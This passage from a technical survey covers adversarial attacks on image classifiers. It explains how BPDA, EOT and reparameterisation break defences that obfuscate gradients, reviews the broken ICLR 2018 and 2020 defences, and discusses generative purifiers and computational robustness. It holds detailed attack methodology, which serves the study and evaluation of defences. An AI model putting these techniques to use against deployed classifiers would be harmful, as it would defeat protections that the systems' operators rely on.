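where ∇L(g(x)) is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the cleaned image and J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g. The first part is easy to compute. J_g is the part that is missing, zero or wrong. But a purifier has to return something close to its input, or it would ruin clean pictures too. If g(x) ≈ x, the identity matrix is a reasonable guess for J_g. One step of the attack then goes as follows:

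1. Run the real defence on the current image to get g(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(x).
3. Take a small step in that direction from x, not from g(x).
4. Project the result back into the budget, and repeat.

Rounding shows why a wrong derivative can still be useful. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, a pixel at 0.48 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43, and the true derivative is zero. BPDA replaces the zero with a nonzero approximation and keeps increasing the pixel. The rounded value stays the same for several steps, but once the pixel passes 0.5 it rounds to 4/7, so a change of about 0.02 in the pixel changes the classifier's input by 0.14.

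BPDA approximates only the direction of the step. The forward pass runs the real defence, so an adversarial example found this way does fool it. Using the identity on both passes would mean attacking the static model and hoping the result transfers. Athalye and colleagues found that this shortcut failed completely against PixelDefend. They also note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

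For defences that optimise, there is a further reason to expect the identity to work. Suppose that g(x) is the exact minimiser of ½‖u − x‖² + R(u) over images u, where R is any penalty, convex or not. Take two inputs x and x′ with outputs u and u′. Each output is at least as good for its own input as the other output would be. Adding these two inequalities cancels R and leaves

(u′ − u) · (x′ − x) ≥ 0.

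When the attacker moves x in some direction, the cleaned image cannot move backwards along that direction, even if the minimiser jumps to another well. The implicit gradient has no comparable property across a jump. This property is weak, because the cleaned image may not move at all, and it holds for the exact minimiser but not for a solver that stops early.

### EOT: averaging over the defence's randomness

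Against a defence that applies a random transformation t to its input, EOT maximises the average loss over draws, using

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))].

The attacker samples several transformations at every step, computes a gradient for each and follows their mean. Taking the gradient before the average, rather than after, is valid if the output varies smoothly with x for each fixed draw. Resizing an image meets this condition, but the random starts in the two-well example did not.

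In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) relied on the number of possible random patterns to defend against attacks. Their defence resizes the image to a random size and randomly pads it with zeros, which gives 12,528 patterns. They called an attack on all of them "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge. Their strongest attack optimised against a small, fixed set of patterns and left one network with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly.

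An attacker does not need to try every pattern, however, because the error of a sample mean depends on the number of draws and how much the gradients vary, and hardly at all on how many patterns exist. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against another randomised defence, which drops activations inside the network. With EOT they reduced the 32.8% to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten. They concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns.

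### Reparameterisation: searching where the loop has nothing to do

The third repair is for optimisation loops, and it avoids differentiating the loop at all. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

Substituting this into the full system gives f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), and the loop has dropped out. The attacker then searches over z for an image that is close to the original and gets the wrong label, by minimising

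‖h(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(h(z)),

where x is now the clean image, ℓ is low when the classifier errs, and c sets the balance between the two aims. For a defence that projects onto the range of a generator G, the natural choice is h = G. An image that G can produce is its own nearest point in the range, so an exact projection returns it untouched. Every adversarial example found in this way lies inside the set that the defence treats as clean.

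The condition g(h(z)) = h(z) holds for the exact minimiser, but the solver that Defense-GAN runs changes images of the form h(z). The attack on the deployed system therefore only partly succeeded.

### The nine defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues checked how common obfuscated gradients were in the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks within each paper's own threat model broke six of these completely and one partially. The table gives the accuracy of each defence on its own, without added adversarial training.

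| Defence | Obfuscation | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ₂ 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
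| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST, ℓ₂ 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

(The ℓ₂ budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel. The 5% for the LID detector sits oddly with the 2% that the same paper reports at half the budget, but the detector fails either way.)

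The same attackers could not reduce the robustness of either form of adversarial training below what its developers had claimed, which makes their other results more convincing. If their methods could break any classifier, robust or not, they should have broken these two as well. Athalye and colleagues caution that adversarial training is hard to carry out on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited protection under other norms.

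Adding an obfuscating defence to adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, had reached 80% accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training. Under BPDA, accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The training had used a weak attack, so the network did not learn to resist stronger attacks.

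### Total variation minimisation

Three of the seven obfuscating defences reconstruct the input by optimisation or search, and one of these is among the input transformations in the table. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, discard a random half of the pixels and look for the simplest image that agrees with the rest:

min_z ‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

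The random mask m is 1 for pixels that the defence keeps and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the total variation TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Small, scattered perturbations raise the total variation, so the minimisation tends to smooth them away.

Guo and colleagues thought this defence was strong because it is difficult to differentiate through the minimisation and because the attacker cannot know the mask. They judged randomness "particularly crucial". In their tests, a network trained on reconstructed images correctly classified between 31% and 48% of adversarial images, depending on the attack, when the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm was 6% of the image's.

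Athalye and colleagues averaged over masks with EOT and used BPDA with the identity in place of the minimisation. Accuracy fell to 0%, and every attack produced the wrong label chosen in advance. The perturbations were 1% as long as the image, a budget at which the strongest transformations had kept over 60% accuracy. (The paper restates this budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another; 0.005 fits typical pixel values.) Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), who proposed a rival defence in *ME-Net*, implemented total variation minimisation themselves on CIFAR-10, and it kept 0.4% accuracy under BPDA.

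Guo and colleagues had tested only attackers who did not know about the transformation, so the 0% result refutes their expectation that an informed attacker would struggle but does not contradict their measurements. Their objective is convex, so it has no separate minima for the solution to jump between. The break is therefore evidence about randomness and awkward solvers, not about non-convexity.

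### PixelDefend

PixelDefend's search for a more probable image does involve a non-convex problem:

max_u p(u), with ‖u − x‖∞ ≤ 16/255.

The probability p comes from PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) describes exact optimisation as intractable, and a standard gradient-based optimiser lowered the probability from most random starting points. The defence instead uses a greedy search that goes through the image row by row and sets each colour value to the most probable one within the allowed range, given the pixels already fixed.

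PixelDefend raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8/255 from 0% for an undefended network to 46%, but those attacks targeted only the classifier. When Song and colleagues unrolled the search to attack the whole system, the gradients vanished, and the attack took about ten hours on 100 images and returned them unchanged. They also argued that because they had trained the generative model and the classifier separately, a direction that makes an image more probable should have little to do with one that makes the classifier fail. Athalye and colleagues would accept only this last reason as an argument for robustness, because it concerns which adversarial inputs exist.

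BPDA made the unrolling unnecessary. Using the identity function on the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9% on adversarial images at ε = 0.031. They tested PixelDefend with a newer version of its generative model than the original defence used, because a trained copy was available. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

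The successful BPDA attack used about as much computing time as the failed attack, so its advantage was a better direction to follow rather than more computation. Song and colleagues report that PixelDefend cleans 3.6 images per second on one graphics card. At that speed, 1,000 BPDA steps take a little under five minutes per image, whereas their failed attack took six.

### The thirteen defences of 2020

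Defenders responded by testing their systems against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from major conferences and circumvented every one with already well-known techniques. Two of the thirteen reconstruct the input by solving a problem much like those above.

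ME-Net drops pixels at random and fills the gaps so that the image, treated as a matrix, has a simple global structure. One version solves

min_M ½ Σ (M_ij − X_ij)² + λ‖M‖∗,

where X is the input image, M its reconstruction, and the sum runs over the pixels that remain. The nuclear norm ‖M‖∗ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and penalising it favours matrices of low rank. This problem is convex too. Yang and colleagues had taken the 2018 results seriously and attacked their own defence with 1,000 steps of BPDA. It kept 40.8% on CIFAR-10, and 52.8% when they added adversarial training, against 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

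Tramèr and colleagues noticed that this attack did not average over the random masks. They mainly studied a faster version of ME-Net that discards small singular values instead of minimising the nuclear norm. The original attack reduced this version's accuracy to 35%, and averaging the gradient over 40 masks at each step reduced it to 15%. The adversarially trained model's accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, although the same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Each reconstruction in the nuclear-norm version took about a second, so they reused the attack on it, and accuracy fell to 13%.

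They then checked BPDA's assumption that the defence's output is close to its input, and found that it did not hold. The output of the faster version was nearly identical to the masked image, with the gaps still in it. Approximating only the reconstruction and differentiating through the mask should have been more accurate, but it worked slightly worse. The remaining accuracy seems to come from the classifier. When they removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier directly, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, which suggests that training on masked images had made it a little more robust.

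The other reconstruction defence, from *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018), targets an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It assumes that a natural image has only k large coefficients in a frequency transform like the one JPEG uses, and that the attacker has corrupted at most t pixels. The solver alternates between estimating the image and estimating the corruption. It subtracts the suspected corruption from the input and keeps the k largest coefficients of what remains. Then it compares the resulting image with the input and takes the t largest differences as the new suspected corruption.

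Keeping exactly k terms is a non-convex constraint, but Bafna and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the solver quickly gets close to the true coefficients. The defence raised accuracy from 0% to 85.7% against one strong attack on pictures of clothing, though that attack did not take the defence into account. Bafna and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone could reverse-engineer the method, because it was "non-differentiable".

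The recovery procedure turned out to be differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote it in software that computes derivatives automatically and ran an existing attack on the complete system, without needing BPDA. The median attack had to change 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a model with no defence. The choice of which terms to keep is discrete, but once the terms are chosen, every remaining operation is linear and passes on a usable gradient. So a non-convex inner problem does not always block gradients, and in this case the defenders had not tried to compute them. The result is consistent with the recovery theorem, which limits how far the recovered image can be from the compressed original. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may exist within that distance.

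### When the solver takes many steps

A harder objection is that BPDA gets weaker as the solver takes more steps. Consider a purifier that starts at the input and runs gradient descent on some penalty. Along a direction with constant curvature c, each step of size η multiplies the effect of an input change by 1 − ηc. Suppose that ηc is 0.1 along one direction, across a well, and −0.1 along another, off a ridge. After five steps the two effects are 0.59 and 1.61, so the identity, which assigns 1 to both, is a fair approximation. After fifty steps they are 0.005 and 117, and the identity is a poor one.

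The identity still assigns 1 to both, so an attacker with an ℓ₂ budget uses most of it on changes that the solver erases. If only one of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image mattered, a ridge direction, and the classifier's gradient were equally large in all of them, only about 1/55 of the perturbation's length would lie along the ridge. The attack might well fail even though a short perturbation along the ridge would succeed.

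Published results are consistent with this. Du and Hill's exact gradients broke long diffusion purifiers that had withstood approximate ones. Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating BPDA as a general-purpose tool and say that the function it replaces must already be almost differentiable. They base this warning on a detector that attacks every input and counts the steps needed to change the label. It rejects inputs that need too many steps and inputs whose predictions change too much under random noise. The detector had withstood its developers' own attack, which used BPDA as part of a loss with four terms. These systems differ in much more than their number of steps, so the results do not isolate its effect.

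Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector without computing gradients through its optimisation loop. They made an adversarial example that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the clean image for a point that passes both tests. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

Another of the thirteen defences makes the network's output jump when the input changes slightly, so the true gradient is valid only in a tiny region. The attack on it averaged gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which reduced an adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. This took two million gradient evaluations per image, and an evaluator who allowed only a few thousand would have reported the model as robust.

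Both attacks support the 2018 view of what robustness is, but neither came from a fixed procedure. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partially broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They also propose an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This applies to BPDA as much as to PGD, so a defence that withstands BPDA with the identity may still have adversarial examples throughout the ball.

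## The view that the optimisation itself removes the perturbation

Defenders of Defense-GAN and its relatives can agree that robustness depends only on which adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. They can argue, as Samangouei and colleagues do, that solving the inner problem removes most of any small perturbation and so leaves few adversarial examples to find. On this view, the difficult gradients are a side effect of how the system computes its answer. If there were a simple formula for the closest image that a generator can produce, the gradients would be easy to compute and the system would be just as robust.

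### The off-manifold argument

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. A picture of a handwritten digit may have a thousand pixels, but a few dozen numbers capture most of the differences between one digit and another. Such images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all pixel values. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, describe the well-known conjecture that adversarial examples lie off this manifold. A classifier is trained only on natural images, so training doesn't control how it behaves elsewhere, and an attacker can exploit the many directions that lead away from the manifold. Projecting the image back onto the manifold undoes movement in those directions. To change the classifier's output, the attacker then has to move the image along the manifold, far enough to turn it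 into a picture of something else.

A flat manifold and a linear classifier show how large this effect can be. Suppose that images have n pixels, that the manifold is a d-dimensional subspace with projection matrix P, and that the classifier's score is w · x, where w points in a random direction. The most that a perturbation of length ε can change the score is

- ε‖w‖ if there is no projection;
- ε‖Pw‖ ≈ ε‖w‖√(d/n) if there is a projection and the attacker allows for it.

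An attacker who ignores the projection and follows w changes the score by only about ε‖w‖ · d/n.

The digit generator in Chen and colleagues' experiments turns 32 numbers into 1,024 pixels, so the projection reduces the informed attack to 18% of its original strength and the uninformed one to 3%. Projection can therefore give real protection without obfuscating gradients, since P is a matrix. But an evaluator who tried only the uninformed attack would overestimate the protection by a factor of more than five.

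The 18% is also optimistic, because it depends on the assumption that w is unrelated to the manifold. Song and colleagues made a similar assumption about PixelDefend's separately trained models, but both models learned from the same images. A classifier has to respond to the differences between classes, which run along the manifold. If w lay entirely within the manifold, projection would not weaken an attack.

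*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) provides some experimental support for the argument. It introduced InvGAN, a version of Defense-GAN in which an encoder network produces an initial code for the input, which gradient descent then refines. Attacks on the classifier alone mostly altered the background of MNIST digits. Attacks on the whole system with BPDA had to erase parts of the strokes, as expected if the optimisation removes all changes except those along the manifold.

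The accuracies also partly fit this view. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 1% on MNIST and 6% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When Lin and colleagues transferred those images to InvGAN, it classified 99% and 87% of them correctly. BPDA lowered these accuracies to 87% and 71%. However, a single gradient step of 0.3 per pixel, computed on the classifier alone, reduced InvGAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 28%. After a change that large, the closest image the generator can produce probably often shows a different type of garment.

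With InvGAN, the classifier labels 66% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% when undefended, so the projection also removes information the classifier needs. Lin and colleagues give no accuracy under BPDA for this dataset. The attack added heavy noise to the images, and from this they conclude that small perturbations rarely fool the system.

A poor gradient approximation could produce the same noise. BPDA assumes that the projected image is close to the input, and this assumption gets less accurate as the generator gets weaker. When Chen and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN on digits, shrinking the code from 32 numbers to 8 raised the average perturbation that BPDA needed from 7.13 to 11.60. An attack that differentiates through the inner problem needed 5.57 with the larger code and 5.76 with the smaller one.

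### Analysis by synthesis

Schott and colleagues object not only to the vulnerable classifier behind a projection but also to the projection itself. Many adversarial examples still look like normal images to people, so there may be little for it to remove. Their alternative, analysis by synthesis (ABS), uses one variational autoencoder per class, which is a generator G_c trained together with an encoder on images of that class only. The cost of explaining an image x as a member of class c is, up to a constant,

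E_c(z; x) = ‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) + ‖z‖₂² / 2,

where σ sets how far an image may stray from its reconstruction. The lowest cost over z corresponds to a bound on the log-probability of x under class c, and the class with the best bound wins. The encoders could find a good z in one step, but they are neural networks that an attacker could fool. Schott and colleagues therefore use them only in training and search for z at test time.

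If we ignore the penalty on z, their robustness guarantee has a simple form. Let r be the distance from the image to its reconstruction under the correct class, and d_c the distance to the nearest image that the generator for a wrong class c can produce. A perturbation of length ε raises r by at most ε and lowers d_c by at most ε, so the label cannot change as long as

ε < (d_c − r)/2 for every wrong class c.

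With the penalty included, the guaranteed size averages 0.69 over the MNIST test set, compared with 0.48 for the earlier guarantee that Schott and colleagues cite. This is a provable form of the removal argument, at least for the exact minimiser, and it does not use gradients.

To see how far the real robustness exceeds the guarantee, Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each image and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. Some attacks need only the system's decisions, such as the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. Others transfer perturbations from a substitute network, or estimate gradients numerically by changing one pixel at a time. They also ran their own attack, Latent Descent, which moves the image towards a wrong class's reconstruction.

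The table gives the median size of the smallest perturbation found, with accuracy at a fixed budget in brackets. The ℓ₀ norm is the number of pixels the attacker changes.

| Model | ℓ₂ (budget 1.5) | ℓ∞ (budget 0.3) | ℓ₀ (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 (8%) | 0.08 (0%) | 9 (19%) |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 0.9 (3%) | 0.34 (64%) | 11 (38%) |
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 1.4 (35%) | 0.34 (88%) | 4 (0%) |
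| ABS | 2.3 (80%) | 0.23 (8%) | 22 (78%) |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 1.3 (39%) | 0.44 (77%) | 36 (82%) |

ABS does best in the norm that its cost function uses. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by up to 0.3 each, so the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm can reach 8.4, and the drop to 8% is not surprising. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also singles out this weakness.

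Rounding every pixel to black or white raises the ℓ∞ accuracy to 77%, but an ordinary network with rounded pixels already reaches 64%, so much of this robustness comes from the rounding. Rounding also makes ℓ₂ attacks easier, because moving a pixel by 0.5 changes the model's input by 1. According to the review, the rounded version does not work for colour images.

Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of computable gradients might have given ABS an unfair advantage. In fact a gradient is available, since ABS compares optimal costs. Let V_c and V_y be the lowest costs for a wrong class c and the correct class y, reached at codes z_c and z_y. The envelope theorem gives

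∇ₓ(V_c − V_y) = (G_y(z_y) − G_c(z_c)) / σ².

The attacker wants to make V_c − V_y negative, and should therefore move the image in the direction from the correct class's reconstruction to the wrong class's. Latent Descent moves the image toward the wrong class's reconstruction but ignores the correct class's term, V_y, which may be why it was not the strongest attack. It needed a median ℓ₂ perturbation of 2.7, compared with 2.6 for the Boundary Attack. DeepFool, which repeatedly makes a linear estimate of the nearest decision boundary, needed 2.4 with numerically estimated gradients.

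### A stronger attack on ABS

Chen and colleagues attacked ABS and Defense-GAN by unrolling a small part of the solver. They first ran the solver to its solution z⋆. They then took five gradient steps uphill and five back down to z⋆, and differentiated through only the descent. They chose the largest step size that still let the solver return to z⋆. They prove that, under conditions that include z⋆ being optimal, this gives approximately the first few terms of the series whose sum is the implicit gradient. The method needs less computation than full unrolling and avoids its vanishing gradients.

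On MNIST they trained ABS to tell threes from fives, and compared their attack with Latent Descent on 100 images. The table shows the average ℓ₂ perturbation. (Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so these distances are twice what they would be on the usual scale.)

| Numbers in the code z | Latent Descent | Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.16 | 4.85 |
| 16 | 5.65 | 4.14 |
| 32 | 5.34 | 3.90 |

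The new attack needs perturbations 21% to 27% smaller than Latent Descent does. It's not clear that the five unrolled steps cause the reduction. For a comparison of optimal costs, the derivative of z⋆ drops out once the solver has converged, so the unrolling should help only where the solver stopped early. The attack also differs from Latent Descent in other ways, such as making a second attempt from an image that the generator can produce and keeping whichever result is closer to the original.

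Chen and colleagues also found that their adversarial images looked more like the originals than the blurry ones from Latent Descent did. Schott and colleagues had considered it a strength of ABS that its adversarial examples resembled a mixture of two digits. Some of that resemblance may come from the attacks they used, at least where Latent Descent found the smallest perturbation.

ABS was still far more robust than the defences whose accuracy fell to zero under BPDA. Chen and colleagues rate both ABS and Defense-GAN as about as robust as adversarial training, even after their attack. With only two classes, the attack has just one wrong class to target, so the same attack on all ten digits would probably need smaller perturbations.

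### Holes in the generator's range

The off-manifold argument depends on the assumption that the images a generator can produce are roughly the natural images. Chen and colleagues checked this by looking at the images Defense-GAN returned for their adversarial examples. Many were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. The projection had worked as intended, since these images are in the generator's range, but that range includes images unlike anything in the training data. They call the regions of the code space that produce such images "holes".

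ABS has holes too, and they grow as the generator becomes more flexible. With 8 numbers in the code, the model for threes could not reconstruct a five well, but with 32 it could. A more flexible generator lowers the guarantee's d_c, the distance from an image to the nearest image that a wrong class can produce. This explains why the perturbations in the table get smaller as the code gets longer.

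Chen and colleagues tried to fix Defense-GAN by penalising codes that did not look like samples from the training distribution, but the generator could still produce unnatural images. They also penalised improbable codes in ABS, but this brought no significant gain. They suggest limiting the generator's power instead.

PurSAMERE, a more recent purifier from Hoang and colleagues, has no generator range to project onto, but a false dip in its score R would mislead the solver much as a hole does.

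### From digits to photographs

Limiting the generator is reasonable for digits, but photographs need a powerful one. In a preliminary experiment, Schott and colleagues got only 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Adding classes also increases the computation, because each class needs its own generator and its own search at test time. With 1,000 classes and 8,000 starting codes per class, ABS would have to evaluate eight million codes for each image before taking any gradient steps.

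*Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, extends classifiers of this kind from digits to "structured colored images". It identifies the same problem with overpowered generators, which can reconstruct images from outside their training distribution, and develops a remedy that it also adapts to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also finds that the choice of similarity measure is critical for complex images, and that a better measure improved the classifiers significantly. This makes sense given the cost function of ABS, which uses squared pixel distance to choose the class. Two photographs of the same dog can be further apart in pixel distance than photographs of a dog and a cat on similar backgrounds.

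The thesis ends by returning to ordinary classifiers with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. It describes the result as an improvement for unprotected models and a promising direction. Generative classifiers have now been applied to more than digits, but the strongest evidence that the optimisation itself removes the perturbation still comes from MNIST.

### Recovering the perturbation along with the image

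If the solver is supposed to separate an image from a perturbation, it could model both. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, assume that an attacked image x′ is approximately G(z) + D·c, where G(z) is the clean image and D·c is the attack. The columns of D, the attack dictionary, are perturbations that PGD found for training images, and c says how much of each to use. The inner problem is

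min over z and c of ‖x′ − G(z) − D·c‖₂² + λ Σ_b ‖c_b‖₂.

Each block b of the dictionary holds the perturbations for one class and one norm, and the penalty favours explanations that use few blocks. The solver starts from Defense-GAN's solution and alternately improves z and c. An ordinary classifier then labels G(z), and the best-fitting block indicates the type of attack.

On MNIST, Thaker and colleagues report the following accuracies.

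| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | Adversarial training, three norms | Generator and dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 94% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0.03% | 90.3% | 62.7% | 75.3% |
| ℓ₂, 2.0 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 70.2% | 89.6% |
| ℓ₁, 10 | 42.0% | 61.8% | 70.4% | 87.8% |
| Average of the three attacks | 28.7% | 73.6% | 67.8% | 84.2% |

The generator and dictionary have the best average, about eleven points above the best adversarially trained network. Their lead is much smaller over an earlier method by the same group, which uses a linear model of clean images instead of a generator and averages 82.8%. On CIFAR-10 the generator and dictionary average 78% and the linear method averages 17%, but these results come from 100 test images, so sampling error alone is around four points for each attack.

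These percentages measure robustness to transfer attacks, not to a white-box attacker, because Thaker and colleagues computed the perturbations on the undefended classifier and then gave the resulting images to the full system. The adversarially trained networks seem to have been attacked directly; one trained only against ℓ₁ attacks scored 0% under ℓ∞. In the linear example, ignoring the projection made the attack more than five times weaker, and here the system also has a dictionary of attacks on the same classifier that the evaluators attacked. Thaker and colleagues say their main aim is to identify the type of attack, not to build a better defence. The system does this correctly for 84% of attacked MNIST images and 56% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would give 33%.

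An attacker who knows the defence has no reason to use perturbations that the dictionary explains well. The dictionary rests on an earlier result that, for piecewise-linear networks, attacks on test images are linear combinations of attacks on training images, but that result covers only attacks on the classifier alone. An attack on the full system would follow different gradients. If the dictionary needed many blocks to represent the resulting perturbation, the penalty might lead the solver to treat part of it as image content. The attacker could also move the input towards another image in the generator's range, leaving nothing for D·c to subtract.

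### The local error bound condition

What sets this work apart from most defences by optimisation is a convergence proof for a non-convex inner problem. Write v for z and c together, f(v) for the squared error without the penalty, and v⋆ for a solution with f(v⋆) = 0. The local error bound condition requires some μ > 0 such that

‖∇f(v)‖₂ ≥ μ ‖v − v⋆‖₂ at every point v on the solver's path.

The condition requires the slope to be at least proportional to the remaining distance, so the solver cannot meet a flat spot before it reaches v⋆. It has to hold only along the solver's path. In the two-well example, at the clean input, it holds for a solver that starts at z = 1 but fails for one that starts at z = −1, because that solver settles at the bottom of the left-hand well, where the slope is zero and the exact minimiser is still almost two units away.

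Thaker and colleagues prove that under this condition the solver converges linearly, meaning that each step multiplies the squared distance to v⋆ by at most a fixed factor below one. The proof also needs a smooth generator, a suitable step size and limited negative curvature. If ρ is the largest curvature of f and −κ the most negative, μ² must exceed 32ρκ/9. When κ is negligible and the step size is 1/ρ, the factor is 1 − (μ/ρ)², so convergence can be slow. With μ/ρ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees only a 5% reduction in the squared distance over the 500 steps used in the experiments, although the solver may do better.

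Reaching v⋆ does not guarantee recovering the original image. On MNIST the dictionary has 6,000 columns, 200 for each combination of ten classes and three norms, but an image has only 784 pixels. If the columns span the pixel space, then for any image G(z), some c makes the error zero. The condition can then hold only for whichever of these solutions the solver happens to approach, and the theorem does not show that this solution is the clean image. The penalty narrows the choice in practice, but for the penalised problem the theorem guarantees only that the objective converges to its minimum, under a related condition. Thaker and colleagues note that the minimiser need not be the true combination of image and attack.

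They checked the condition on artificial problems with a one-layer generator, where they knew the solution. The solver always converged, with average values of μ between 0.013 and 2.61 for several non-random generators. These generators used an activation function with a kink, so they don't quite satisfy the theorem's smoothness assumption. For generators trained on real images, the condition is a conjecture. Thaker and colleagues support it by noting that on CIFAR-10 the inversion usually ended at an image of the correct class, whatever class it started from. However, their procedure for finding a starting point drew 10,000 codes and ran 3,000 iterations for each, so its success is weak evidence of how well a single run would do.

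A well-behaved inner problem would also make the defence easier to attack. If the error bound holds throughout a neighbourhood of v⋆, not only along one path, then the curvature at v⋆ is at least μ in every direction. The implicit gradient then exists and is bounded, as it is when the inner problem is strongly convex. If the same bound holds for every input within the budget, and v⋆ changes continuously with the input, then the solution never jumps between wells, and the gradients PGD uses on the full system are as reliable as those of an ordinary smooth network.

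A defender who believes that the optimisation removes the perturbation could test this by differentiating the minimiser and attacking the complete system, which Thaker and colleagues did not do. If that attack failed, missing gradients could not be the reason.

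## The view that a costly attack counts as robustness

Under the third view of gradient failure, a classifier has computational robustness if no attacker with realistic computing power can find adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, even though they may exist. This is the standard we apply to encryption. An attacker who tried every possible key would eventually find the right one, but with a 128-bit key and a trillion guesses per second, this would take about five billion billion years on average, so nobody regards the existence of the key as a flaw.

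Athalye and colleagues rejected limits on the attacker's computation, but their example compared an attack that takes one second with one that takes ten. Cryptography relies on a much larger gap. Adding one bit to a key barely slows down the people who hold it, but doubles the work of anyone who has to guess it. A proponent of a defence that solves a non-convex problem for each input would hope that fooling it requires an infeasible search, while running it takes little computation.

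### A game against a bounded attacker

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define computational robustness through a game, as cryptographers define the security of encryption and signatures. A challenger trains a classifier h, draws a fresh input x with its correct label y, and gives both to the attacker, who may also query h and draw further examples. The attacker returns an altered input x′ that differs from x in at most b positions, and wins if h(x′) is a wrong label. The classifier may output a special symbol, ★, to signal that it has detected tampering, in which case the attacker loses.

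The classifier is computationally robust with risk α if no polynomial-time attacker can win with a probability noticeably above α. An attack runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Cryptographers treat this as a rough approximation of what is feasible. The challenger also runs in polynomial time, so an attacker who claims to have broken the system can prove it by winning the game.

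### A task protected by signatures

Garg and colleagues construct a task with this property from digital signatures. Only someone with the secret signing key can feasibly sign a new message, but anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature.

The construction starts with any classifier h, however fragile. Each natural input in the new task has the form (x, σ, c), where x is an input for h, σ is a short signature on x made with a fresh pair of keys, and c is the verification key written in an error-correcting code. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It answers h(x) if the signature is valid and ★ if it is not.

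Changing σ alone does not help an attacker, because h still receives the same x. Changing x requires a signature on the new x, which the attacker cannot feasibly produce. The attacker could sign anything after replacing the verification key with their own, but the error-correcting code prevents this within the budget. If the code can correct 1,000 wrong bits, the classifier recovers the original key unless the attacker changes more than that.

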